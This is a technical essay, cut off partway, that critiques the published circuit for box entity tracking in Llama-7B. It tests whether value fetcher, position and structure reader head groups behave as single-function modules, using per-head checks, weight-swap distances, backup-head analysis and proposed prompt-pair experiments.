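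The missing counterpart to operation invariance would be easy to add. For Group A, the alternate prompt could keep the correct object but change its letter and position. If the document is now third, in Box A, patching a group that carries only the object should leave the answer as "document". If the answer becomes "cross", the group has also transferred the position. For Group B, the alternate prompt could keep the position but change the object and letter. If the book is now first in the list and the question is about its box, patching a group that carries only the position should again leave the answer as "document". An answer of "book" would mean that the group had transferred the object. Training on these cases along with the original desiderata would favour heads with one function over heads with several.

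Even then, the mask would include or exclude each head as a whole, including any head with several functions. In one head from the missing-name task, *Beyond Components* found a direction that gave high values to names, such as 5.22 for "Kevin", and low values to words like "the" and "of". Along another direction, words for entities averaged +3.52 and words for actions −4.44. If a head in Group A wrote the object along one direction and the position along another, patching the head would transfer both, and the object test would still be positive.

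*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies DCM to smaller units, training the mask on directions in the residual stream instead of on heads. For each selected direction, it replaces the original run's value with the alternate run's, leaving the other directions unchanged. This can find separate object and position signals even where the same heads produce both.

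## Whether heads in the same group do the same job

When Prakash and colleagues patched the Group A heads together, the model tended to name the object from the other prompt, but this does not show that every head in the group fetches the object. In 2026 Haklay and colleagues, including four of the five researchers from the original study, checked the heads one by one and found large differences between them.

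They had set out to evaluate an AI agent. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, ran its own experiments on each head of a published circuit and wrote a description of what the head does. For several heads in Group A, the description did not match the label "value fetcher". Since the agent could have been wrong, Haklay and colleagues measured the heads directly. (Agreement would have been weak evidence anyway. When they asked the same model about the circuit without any experiments, it replied that it had no specific information, then outlined a broadly similar algorithm from one example prompt.)

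### Three checks on each value fetcher head

A value fetcher head should attend to the correct object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues ran three checks on all 40 heads, using 500 examples:

1. *Attention:* how often does the head attend most to the correct object? A fetcher should score high.
2. *Output:* how often does the head's output favour an incorrect object from the list over every other word? To find out, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's own final step to an intermediate vector and so converts it into scores for words. A fetcher should score low.
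3. *Patching:* how often does the probability of the correct object rise by at least 1% when the head's output comes from a different prompt? A rise suggests that the head had been holding the correct answer back, so a fetcher should score low here too.

| Head or layers | Attends most to the correct object | Output favours an incorrect object | Patching raises the correct object |
|---|---|---|---|
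| L15H5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| L18H3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| L21H3 | 72% | 26% | 3% |
| L24H5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| L14H13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| Average of the 22 heads in layers 14–19 | 53% | 12% | 9% |
| Average of the 18 heads in layers 20–29 | 25% | 41% | 13% |

L15H5 and L18H3 attend to the correct object about as reliably as their label suggests. L24H5 does so in 17% of cases, close to the 14% expected from picking one of seven objects at random. Its output favours an incorrect object in 66% of cases, so it may copy objects from the list without distinguishing the right one. L14H13 hardly ever attends most to the correct object, and its output never favours an incorrect one, so it probably doesn't copy objects.

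Only 12 of the 40 heads attend most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. Eleven of the 12 are in layers 15 to 19, and the other is L21H3. Group A may therefore contain at least two kinds of head: earlier ones that pick out the correct object, and later ones that write objects into the residual stream less selectively. Haklay and colleagues do not propose this division, and some earlier heads don't fit it, since L16H23 and L17H27 also have attention scores of only 31% and 32%.

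Some heads could have scored low even if they do the same job as the rest of their group. Many heads attend mostly to the opening token of any text, apparently by default. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), such heads made up 35–63% of the total, depending on the model. Haklay and colleagues left the opening token out of the attention patterns they gave their agent, but they do not say whether they also left it out of the attention check. If they did not, a head that attends mostly to the opening token and gives the rest of its attention to the correct object would fail the check.

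The model's own errors could also lower the scores of the whole group, but they do not easily explain why those scores range from 2% to 90%. Llama-7B answers only 66% of ordinary box prompts correctly, and if Group B passes on the wrong position, a fetcher that works properly will attend to the wrong object. However, a wrong position should affect every fetcher that receives it, and L15H5 attended to the correct object in 90% of cases.

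The other two checks are weaker evidence. A head that writes nothing resembling an object passes the output check, as L14H13 did. A head with no effect on the answer passes the patching check, because replacing its output changes nothing. The checks also rank the heads differently. L15H5 has the best score for attention but is among the ten worst for patching. Only five heads (L15H13, L15H18, L17H28, L18H3 and L18H28) score more than 50% on attention and less than 10% on each of the others. Those cut-offs are arbitrary, but looser ones would still leave out many of the 40.

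### How a mixed group can pass a joint test

The object test can succeed with such a mixed group because heads add their outputs to the same residual stream. Suppose the alternate prompt's correct object is "cup" and its list also contains "book". The first patched head raises the score of "cup" by 3. The second raises "cup" by 1 and "book" by 1.5, and the third raises only "book", by 1. Together they add 4 to "cup" and 2.5 to "book", so the model outputs "cup". Only the first head has fetched the correct object. The second would look much like L24H5 in the output check, because its output favours the wrong word.

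Training the mask would not necessarily have removed the second head. The loss that Prakash and colleagues used falls as the target word's score rises and does not depend on the scores of other words. In the object test, the target appears in the alternate prompt but not in the original, so patching a head that copies every object in its list raises the target's score, even if the head has no information about which box the question concerns. With a penalty of only 0.01 per head, the mask would keep the head. All 40 heads may have been selected this way.

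*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) shows the general point in a toy model with three attention heads and three features. If c_hj is the weight that head h gives to feature j, the model's output depends only on the totals

w_j = c_1j + c_2j + c_3j.

The training objective determines the best total for each feature, but not how the heads divide it. A total of 1 could come from one head, from three equal shares, or from contributions of 2, −1 and 0. A joint patch measures only the total, so it cannot distinguish these cases. In this toy model, gradient descent from small random weights concentrates each feature in a single head. Training can therefore produce specialised heads even when the objective doesn't require them, and checking whether it has means examining the heads individually.

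Parts of a group can also carry different pieces of the same answer. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of small attention units to reproduce the output of the attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B. For the prompt "36+62=", they found three units that move information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so patching the three units together should transfer the number, although none of them carries it alone.

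A head's contribution to a task can also vary. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) scored heads as helping, hindering or irrelevant to a task, and repeated the scoring with different random seeds. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads scored at least 0.5 for helping or hindering in at least one seed, but only a small fraction did so in every seed. The paper suggests that what a head does depends on what the other heads are doing. If so, testing heads one at a time could miss a contribution that appears only in combination, though testing them jointly can hide a head that contributes nothing.

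### Exchanging the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test of whether two heads are interchangeable. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. The test has four steps:

1. Exchange the query and key weights of two heads, which determine where each head attends. Compare the model's probabilities for the next word before and after.
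2. Restore the weights, then exchange the value and output weights, which determine what each head writes. Make the same comparison.
3. Average the two changes to get a distance between the heads.
4. Repeat for every pair of heads in the circuit, using 40 examples of the task.

In symbols, the distance is

d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical.

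The silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance from the other members of its group, and b its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, a score near 0 means that heads are about as close to another group as to their own, and a negative score means that they are closer to another group.

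| Task and model | Random groups | Published groups | AI agent's groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing name, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Missing name, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Boxes, Llama-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups for the box task score 0.17. A head with exactly this score is on average 17% closer to the other members of its group than to the members of the nearest other group. This difference is small, and many individual heads could be closer to another group than to their own. The box-task groups are still among the better ones by this measure, and the agent's groupings, which averaged −0.13 and never rose above −0.09, did not improve on them.

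Comparison with random groupings makes the published grouping look better than it is. A random grouping scores below zero almost automatically. The formula compares a head's own group with the nearest other group, and among several random groups, one will usually be closer by chance. A score of −0.24 therefore doesn't mean that the random groups are worse than arbitrary. The random groups also match the groups that the AI systems produced only in size, and don't keep together heads from similar layers or heads that work at the same token.

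Depth could account for part of the 0.17. Among the heads that Haklay and colleagues tested, Group C lies in layers 1 to 11 and Group A in layers 14 to 29, so swapping heads between the groups moves weights across more layers than most swaps within either group. Weights trained to read the residual stream in layer 9 may work badly in layer 24 even if the two heads do similar jobs. Token position could also contribute, because swapping two Group A heads mainly disturbs the final token, while swapping a Group A head with a Group C head also disturbs the letter in the question. This damages two steps of the chain, which alone could make the heads look more different.

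In the published grouping, only the boundary between Groups A and B separates heads at the same token, so the score may reflect where the groups act more than what they do. The agent's groupings also kept the token positions apart and still scored below zero, so separating heads by token position does not guarantee a positive score. But the agent could divide the heads at the final token into several groups, and every extra group at that token gives each head another nearby group. A fairer baseline would shuffle heads only among groups at the same token and in nearby layers.

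The distance also depends on how important the heads are, not only on how similar they are. Exchanging two heads that barely affect the answer changes little, even if they have nothing in common. L14H13 and L24H5 could appear close for this reason. Publishing the silhouette of each head in Group A would help, because the average over the whole circuit cannot show whether the earlier and later heads form one cluster or two.

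### The same heads on ordinary text

All these tests used task prompts, which make up almost none of the text a model processes. A head's label may not describe what it does outside the task it was named for. Researchers labelled L2H6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head for its part in a task where the model supplies a missing name, but when Haklay and colleagues ran it on ordinary text, it fitted that label in only 42% of cases. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises the practice of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it and naming them after it, because this produces a list of separate types that hides how the heads are related.

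A head can fail to fit its name because it does several unrelated jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work identified an early-layer head that helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, the same head also links the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. For years, the head attends strongly only from 1000 to 1986, a narrower range than the examples suggested.

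In other cases, a head has one broad job and its name is too narrow. Luger and colleagues examined a head in the same model that earlier work had linked to choosing the answer in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In both dialogues and classification tasks, it copied the content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to output. Its activations formed a single cloud instead of clusters. The researchers' best guess is that the head has a single function, but they had examined only a handful of examples and could not state the function precisely enough to test it.

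A third head fit neither description. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the cities was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. It seemed to pick out the item that does not belong. But on ordinary text, many of its strongest examples had no odd one out, and some had nothing to do with places. Luger and colleagues think they found only part of what the head does.

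The better heads in Group A may resemble the answer-selection head. Copying an object from the place that another signal indicates is useful for much more than tracking boxes, so "value fetcher" could be too narrow a name for this operation. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) gives some support for heads having such broad jobs. It reports that strengthening certain heads' attention to particular words could improve translation for different word relations, languages and linguistic phenomena. One such head is L25H4 in EuroLLM 9B. According to the paper, this suggests that what these heads write has some component in common across the tasks. Testing whether the heads in Group A share such a component would require prompts about more than boxes.

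Some heads that matter for a task do little that is distinctive on other text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares heads' behaviour on ordinary text with a prediction based on averages. In Gemma-2-2B, some of the most predictable heads can transfer a task from one prompt to another when researchers patch them. In GPT-2, the heads that detect the repeated name in the missing-name task were also highly predictable. If Group A's heads are like this, a random sample of text would show their routine behaviour but not what they do in a list of boxes.

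Roles can change during training too. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked which heads OLMo-7B used to recall facts. Heads that contributed broadly kept their roles fairly well. Heads tied to the answer of a single fact changed most. Of the heads in this group either at 838 billion training tokens or in the finished model, only about a fifth were in it at both points. A list of the heads in a specialised group may therefore hold for only one version of a model, even when the model keeps the ability.

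### Functions spread over several heads

Even if single heads have mixed behaviour, the function could be well defined but divided among them. Under this hypothesis, which researchers call attention superposition, one attention function is spread over several heads, and each head takes part in several functions. If so, the poor scores of L24H5 would be only weak evidence against an object module, and would show that the module is made of parts of heads.

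A head can have several jobs without superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that a head writes a many-dimensional vector, so it can send unrelated signals in different directions that later layers can distinguish. A single neuron can write in only one direction and needs other neurons to make its meaning clear. Finding three behaviours in one head is therefore not evidence that any of them extends to other heads.

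Researchers look for spreading with sparse decompositions, which replace a layer's few heads with many simpler units, only a few of them active at a time. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) decomposed the output of attention layers this way to inspect every head in GPT-2 small. He et al. also gave the units their own attention patterns. In each layer of Pythia-160M, they replaced 12 heads with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at any token, and then traced the units back to the original heads.

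About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two heads, and the remaining quarter from three or more. One unit that predicts the word "you" from an earlier occurrence drew almost equally on two heads in layer 5. The share of units spread over several heads is uncertain, because He and colleagues give it as about 25% in their main text, not the half that these figures imply.

In *Progress on Attention*, preliminary work published in 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea that functions are spread across heads. They trained 100,000 features to imitate the attention in an 18-layer model, first letting each feature use any mixture of the heads in its layer, then restricting each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often linked words that seemed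 unrelated. In a second experiment, a set of features covering layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as separate sets for the two layers. Functions may therefore extend across layers as well as heads, which would be consistent with a group like A that runs from layer 14 to layer 29.

Such results show that a description in terms of mixtures is more compact, but they don't show that the model computes this way. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) notes that the success of sparse decompositions does not directly test the superposition hypothesis. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic and writing a year after Jermyn and colleagues, suspect that attention superposition exists but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that makes no sense in any one head but becomes clear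 when several heads are viewed together. They also warn that current decompositions use only units that each write in a single direction. Copying an arbitrary word needs many directions, so these decompositions will split one copying function into many pieces even if a single head performs all of it.

Group A is supposed to copy arbitrary words, so counting sparse units could exaggerate how divided the group is. A simpler experiment would be to add up the outputs of the 28 heads that did not attend mainly to the correct object in most examples, and apply the logit lens to the sum. If the sum favours the correct object, those heads fetch it jointly. If it favours incorrect objects or no object, the group's label does not fit them even as a set.

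*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* was able to find attention behaviours that span several heads because it splits the model's weights without choosing heads as units in advance. Its four-layer model divides into about 10,000 active pieces, of which about 205 matter at a given token. The method counts pieces as unnecessary only if the output is preserved when any combination of them is removed. If the test only removed all of them at once, two pieces that cancel each other would both seem unnecessary. The pieces only partly meet this standard. They pass when an automated search for harmful removals runs for about 20 steps, but fail badly at 160 steps. Applying the same standard to Group A would mean removing its weaker heads in many different combinations.

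### A module for one task only

One defense of the published groups is that they were never meant to describe all text, since Prakash and colleagues described a circuit for the box task. A head can work as a value fetcher in that task and link the halves of years elsewhere, and both roles can be real. On this view, the 42% score of the previous-token head is irrelevant, because ordinary text is the wrong place to test a head's role in a particular task.

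*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* assigns roles to heads based on their attention on inputs from the task under study, because roles depend on the inputs. When it repeated this with different samples of the same task, 77–87% of heads received the same label. This suggests that a head's role can be consistent within a task even if it disappears outside it, although the labels describe attention patterns and not the information a head carries.

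Restricting the claim in this way leaves open that a group's heads have other jobs elsewhere, in which case editing their weights to improve box tracking could damage those jobs. A researcher could still patch the heads while the model processes a box prompt, since that doesn't affect other text. The modules would then be useful for explaining box tracking but much less useful for repairing or retraining the model.

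The reply also doesn't apply to the heads that failed on the box task itself. L24H5 favoured an incorrect object in 66% of box prompts, and L14H13 almost never attended mainly to the right one. The claim that every head in Group A fetches the correct object is therefore wrong even within the task. A smaller group containing only the heads that do fetch it might justify the name. Testing this would require patching those heads alone to see whether the object still transfers, then patching the others to see whether anything does.

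## The heads that fit none of the three functions

Group D has no known function, unlike Group A, whose function is clear even though only some of its heads fetch the correct object. Group D's five heads are L8H21, L12H23, L11H9, L8H12 and L11H23, and they work at the earlier mention of the queried letter, the "F" in "The apple is in Box F". Prakash and colleagues found them in the last step of path patching, where they had the strongest effect on Group C's values. The object, label and position tests did not reveal what these heads carry, so the researchers named them "structure reader heads" because they attend mainly to the words of their own segment. The group's function was also unclear in two fine-tuned versions of the model, where the group is several times larger, and the researchers called it "a mystery".

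The name has since come to imply a function. Haklay and colleagues compared their AI agent's explanations with a written description of each published group, in which Group D is described as processing the structure of the context and gathering information about each box. An attention pattern can't show that, because it shows only which words a head attends to. A head that attends to "The apple is in Box" might copy the object, copy the object's place in the list, or write something that no later head uses.

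### Removing one group at a time

Prakash and colleagues removed each group by mean ablation, once from the full model and once from the circuit alone, in which they had already ablated all the other heads. The difference between the two accuracies is the incompleteness score for the removed heads K:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

M is the full model. As before, C is the circuit and F is the accuracy. If the circuit contained every head that matters, it would lose as much accuracy as the full model, and the score would be near zero.

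| Removed heads | Full model | Circuit alone | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Group A (40) | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Group B (7) | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Group C (20) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Group D (5) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Random sets from the circuit, average | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Without Group D, the full model's accuracy falls from 0.66 to 0.58, which is 40 fewer correct answers out of 500. The drop is about 2.6 times the standard error that two separate samples of 500 would give, so the effect is probably real. In the circuit alone, accuracy falls by 0.20, far too large to be chance.

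Group D is therefore useful, but the model can mostly do without it. Removing its five heads causes a loss of 0.20 when no outside heads can help and only 0.08 when they can, which suggests that heads outside the circuit make up for more than half of the loss. Group D is also small, and its loss in the full model averages 1.6 percentage points per head, slightly more than the 1.2 points for Group A. These averages are rough because the effects of removing heads don't simply add up, but they are a reason not to call the individual heads weak.

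Mean ablation may also understate what Group D does. All the prompts follow one pattern, so the third box label is always at the same token position. If the ablation averages across prompts at each position, it preserves anything that Group D writes at the third label in every prompt, including a signal for "third". It would then remove only what varies between prompts, such as the object and the letter.

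Breaking down the 40 lost answers by place in the list would help show what Group D does. If they concern mostly the middle boxes, Group D may help to distinguish neighbouring places, but if they are spread evenly, it probably does something needed for every item.

### Whether Group D supplies Group C

According to Prakash and colleagues, Group C works out the object's position using information that Group D has collected. A head can only affect heads in later layers, so the published lists show which Group D heads could affect which Group C heads. The last column of the table below assumes that the 14 Group C heads that Haklay and colleagues list are the 14 that the position mask selected, as the matching totals suggest.

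| Heads in Group D | Heads in Group C that they can reach | Of these, selected for position |
|---|---|---|
| L8H12, L8H21 | 12 heads in layers 9–13 | 7 |
| L11H9, L11H23 | L12H0, L13H0, L13H14 | 0 |
| L12H23 | L13H0, L13H14 | 0 |

Eight heads in Group C come too early to receive anything from Group D: L1H9, L4H4, L6H10, L7H9, L7H17, L7H26, L8H1 and L8H22. All of them except L8H1 are position heads, so half of the 14 position heads work without input from Group D. Unless those seven contribute almost nothing, the vector at the earlier "F" must already contain some position information by layer 8.

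The proposed link can hold for at most two Group D heads and seven position detectors. The other three Group D heads can reach only Group C heads that the position mask left out. If those three do work through Group C, they may be passing on something other than position.

The removal results also suggest that Group C depends only weakly on Group D. Removing Group C leaves the full model at 0.04, while removing Group D leaves it at 0.58, so most of the information Group C uses evidently comes from elsewhere. Even the 0.08 that Group D contributes need not pass through Group C, because heads at the final token could read the earlier "F" directly, and the removal test would include that effect.

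Two members of Group D, L11H23 and L12H23, are position heads elsewhere in the prompt. Both passed the position test at the final "the", and L11H23 also passed it at the letter in the question. If the vector at "apple" contains the word's place in the list, L11H23 would probably copy that place to the earlier "F", since it does something similar at the two later tokens. The position test found no such effect, perhaps only because the head's output at the earlier "F" can reach just three Group C heads, none of which passes on position. The head could therefore write a position signal there without changing the answer.

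### Roles that the three tests could miss

A patching test can detect a signal only if the signal differs between the two prompts and can lead the model to the target answer. Being insensitive to the object, label and position tests is therefore not the same as having no function. Four roles would suit heads that read their own segment:

- *Marking segments.* The heads could mark "apple" and "F" as parts of one item. Both prompts in each test use the same sentence pattern, so the mark would be the same in both, and patching it would change nothing.
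- *Tying the object to the label.* The heads could write something about "apple" into the vector at "F". In the object test, the patch would then tie the original box to "cup". Group A copies objects from the list, and the original list has no cup, so the tie would lead nowhere.
- *Creating an order index.* The heads could give the label its place in the list. The position test should detect this.
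- *General upkeep.* The heads could signal that the text is a list, or keep the vector at "F" in the range that later heads expect. This would also be the same in both prompts.

The negative results are evidence against only one of these roles, the order index, and that evidence is weak because three of the five heads have no route to a position detector.

Better prompt pairs could separate the four. The original prompt could list, in the usual wording, the apple in Box F, then the computer in Box Q and the document in Box X, and end with a question about Box F. Each alternate list in the table ends with the same question, and the patch replaces Group D's output at the first "F".

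| Role | Alternate prompt | Expected effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Marking segments | "The apple is here, Box F contains the computer, Box Q contains the document." | "computer" gains, because "F" now opens an item instead of closing one |
| Tying object to label | "The document is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, the apple is in Box X." | "document" gains |
| Order index | "The computer is in Box Q, the apple is in Box F, the document is in Box X." | "computer" gains |
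| General upkeep | Ordinary prose that contains the letter F | "apple" loses, but no other object gains in particular |

In the pair that tests tying, Box F stays first, so an order index would leave the answer at "apple". In the pair that tests the order index, Box F keeps its object, so a tie between object and label would leave the answer unchanged. If the heads do upkeep, a patch from another list of boxes should do no harm. Removing the group changes few answers, so measuring how far each patch shifts the scores of "apple" and competing answers would be more useful than counting how often the answer switches. It would also make sense to patch the two heads in layer 8 separately from the three later ones.

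In the tests by Prakash and colleagues, Group B's position signal held up as well without commas as in any other variant. So if the model does mark segments, position information can survive without commas, the most obvious sign of a boundary.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* argues that Group D ties objects to labels. In CodeLlama-13B, the researchers traced one circuit for objects in the initial list and another for objects added later, as in "Put the watch into Box 1". The two versions of Group D had few heads in common. But when the researchers swapped one circuit's Group D for the other's, accuracy stayed higher than when they swapped any other group, and they concluded that both versions bind objects to boxes.

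High accuracy after an exchange could also mean that the group matters little. In Llama-7B, the circuit keeps about 70% of its accuracy without Group D, so it might tolerate almost any replacement. Removing the group from the CodeLlama circuits without replacing it would distinguish between the two explanations. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy stayed high after exchanging Group A, B or D, but not Group C.

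A second experiment in the same paper better supports some kind of link. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from the vector at a box label whether a given object was in that box. They then erased the information the classifiers used, one layer at a time. For a "Put" phrase, erasing it in a few early layers made the model omit the new object while still naming the box's original contents. The model therefore uses information about a particular object in the label's vector. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so some head at the label must have copied this information from the object, and Group D's heads are in the right place to do so.

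However, the erasure affected the whole vector rather than the output of particular heads. If removing Group D made the classifiers fail, this would show that the group writes the information. The tie between an object and its label could be a binding ID, a vector that both share. It could also exist without Group D. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* reports that pruning eliminated a comparable "binding anchor" group in Gemma-9B, perhaps because the information was already in the residual stream.

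### Members of Groups B and C without a position role

Some heads in Groups B and C also have no identified function, because the position mask left them out. In Group B these appear to be L13H0 and L13H14. Comparing the original lists with the later one from Haklay and colleagues suggests that the six in Group C are L8H1, L10H15, L11H7, L12H0, L13H0 and L13H14.

Two heads fail in both groups, at two different tokens. This makes a rounding accident less likely, though still possible, and suggests that these heads do something else. Both survived the pruning, so each contributes something to the circuit.

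Group D and the eight entries that the mask left out together make up 13 of the circuit's 72 entries, or 18%. Some of the 13 may form a separate route. The three later heads in Group D can pass information to L12H0, L13H0 and L13H14 in Group C, which can in turn pass it to the Group B heads in layers 14, 16 and 19. The content of such a route is unknown, but it could be the letter, which the poor label test may have missed, or a weak copy of the position signal.

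Removing Group D alone lowers the circuit's accuracy from about 0.66 to 0.46, so a module list with only the object and position functions would probably leave out something the circuit needs. Removing all 13 entries at once would be a simple check. If accuracy stayed near 0.66, the object and position heads would be enough by themselves.

### Heads outside the circuit

The incompleteness scores show that heads outside the 72 entries also contribute, though some scores are better evidence of this than others. With Group C removed, the score is only 0.02, but both accuracies are so close to zero that they could hardly differ. The low score is therefore not evidence that the circuit contains every head that performs Group C's function.

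The score for Group A is 0.19, but without the group the full model's accuracy is also just 0.19, not far above the chance level of 0.14, and the circuit's accuracy is 0.00. The heads outside the circuit may therefore do little more than keep the model naming objects from the list, which the circuit alone no longer does. Group D's smaller score of 0.12 is better evidence of shared work, because both accuracies are well above chance.

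Comparing Groups B and C suggests that the published chain is missing another part. In that chain, Group C affects the answer only through Group B, so removing Group C should do no more damage than removing Group B. But the full model's accuracy is 0.04 without Group C and 0.23 without Group B. Other heads at the final token probably read Group C's output too, which agrees with the modest patching results for Group B. Group C's average output might also push the later heads toward wrong answers, which would explain why accuracy falls below chance as well. Sorting the wrong answers would show whether the model outputs the wrong object or no object at all when Group C is removed.

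Extra heads of this kind weaken the modular account only slightly. If they carry position from Group C to Group A, they belong in Group B, and the module is larger than the published list. They would be a bigger problem if they carried a mixture of signals, or if their role changed when other heads were missing.

### Backup heads

Heads change roles in this way in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over copying names once the usual heads are removed. Prakash and colleagues suggest that such heads may also contribute to the incompleteness scores in Llama-7B.

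The original search could easily have missed them, because path patching measures each connection while the rest of the model works normally. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head to any score that examines heads one at a time in the intact model. Their alternative is to remove a set of main heads S and see whether another head u becomes more important:

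growth(u) = E(u, with S removed) − E(u, with S present)

E measures how much the model's output changes when u is removed as well. An irrelevant head has little effect whether or not S has been removed. A head that always matters has a similar effect in both cases, so the subtraction cancels most of its score. A backup head has a small effect while S is present and a larger one once S is removed.

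In GPT-2 small, S consisted of the three main heads that copy the name, and eight other heads were known backups. The growth score ranked a backup above a non-backup 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads instead of S, chosen because they were at a similar depth and removing them did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, no better than guessing. Adding the highest-ranked heads to the circuit lowered its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

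The same procedure would work in Llama-7B, with each of the four groups in turn as S. Group D looks like the most promising place to start, because removing it has only a mild effect. Removing the three main heads in GPT-2 small had a similarly mild effect. The model's preference for the correct name changed by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because the backups took over. Llama-7B loses most of its accuracy without Group A, so any backups for that group can't replace it.

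A group of heads with good backups can still be a module, but it is harder to recognise as one because removing either the group or its backups alone may have little or no effect. Showing a double dissociation, or switching the function off, would then require removing both.

A model can partly compensate for a removed head without backup heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found partial compensation for many heads in the later layers, even in the last layer, where no later head or MLP could compensate. Gong and colleagues describe one mechanism that needs no other head. Removing a component can change the model's normalisation, which rescales everything that remains. This could explain some of Llama-7B's resilience, in which case there would be no missing heads behind that part.

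### Heads that work against the answer

Some heads outside the circuit may lower the model's accuracy, which would explain why Llama-7B does better, at 0.77, with only the larger Goat-7B circuit active. Prakash and colleagues compare the suspected heads to two "negative" heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Those heads attend to the correct name and make it less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being confidently wrong.

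The gain varies with the circuit. Prakash and colleagues also traced a 175-entry circuit in FLoat-7B, a version of Llama-7B trained on the same arithmetic data as Goat-7B but without the low-rank limit on how the weights can change. Llama-7B reaches 0.69 with only that circuit active, so leaving out most of the heads is not enough to reach 0.77. The Goat-7B circuit must leave out more of the harmful heads or include more of the helpful ones.

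Other models show similar gains when heads are removed. In Gemma-2-2B, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that the circuit for the initial list did better than the full model, and it also attributes this to heads outside the circuit suppressing the correct object. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed the output of the heads with the most positive or most negative contribution scores in code models. In a 15-billion-parameter model, this increased the number of correct predictions on one task by up to 271, but removing too many of these heads made every correct prediction wrong.

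If ablating a head improves performance, the head may oppose the correct answer or may only add noise. A head that copies objects at random would favour the wrong one in most prompts, and replacing its output with an average would remove that noise. An opposing head should lower the correct object's score consistently. Path patching already separates the two kinds of head to some extent, because opposing heads receive positive scores. Prakash and colleagues kept only the heads with the most negative scores, so the heads with the most positive scores are the natural candidates to check for opposition.

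Opposing heads could also explain part of the incompleteness. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied what happens in GPT-2 small after removing the heads that copy the name. Backup heads attend more to the name and raise its score, while negative heads attend less to it and so suppress it less. Both changes help the model answer correctly, but only the backup heads take over the missing function. If Llama-7B has such negative heads, removing Group A would make them suppress the answer less, and the full model would do better than the circuit even without spare value fetchers.

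None of the three functions covers suppression. A complete modular account would need either a fourth function for it or evidence that the opposing heads carry ordinary object information with the sign reversed.

### The MLP layers

The last part of the remainder is the MLPs, which the search left out. Testing them one at a time could be misleading because, like the heads with backups, each may seem dispensable alone. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP after the first layer and the model still performed well, but it failed when they removed them all.

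MLPs could matter especially for Group D. Its heads bring the words of the segment together at the label, and an MLP at that token could then turn them into a tag for "apple" or for "first in the list". In that case, no test of the heads' output would find the tag, and path patching would not reveal that the heads collect the words while the MLP produces the tag.

One could test this by ablating the MLPs in layers 8 to 12, only at the earlier "F", with and without also ablating Group D. If the MLPs process what Group D collects, ablating both should do little more damage than ablating the MLPs alone. If the damage from ablating both equals the sum of the damage from ablating each, Group D and the MLPs probably contribute separately.

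## Fine-tuned models and whether one group can be improved separately

If the groups of heads are modules, training could improve one group and leave the others unchanged. Prakash and colleagues looked for such a case in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, all small and now long outdated. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B with LoRA, a method that limits how the weights can change, and FLoat-7B without it.

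Fine-tuning on conversations barely changed accuracy on the box task, from 0.66 for Llama-7B to 0.67 for Vicuna-7B. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised it to 0.82 in both models trained that way, although arithmetic problems don't involve tracking what is in a box.

### The same heads in the fine-tuned models

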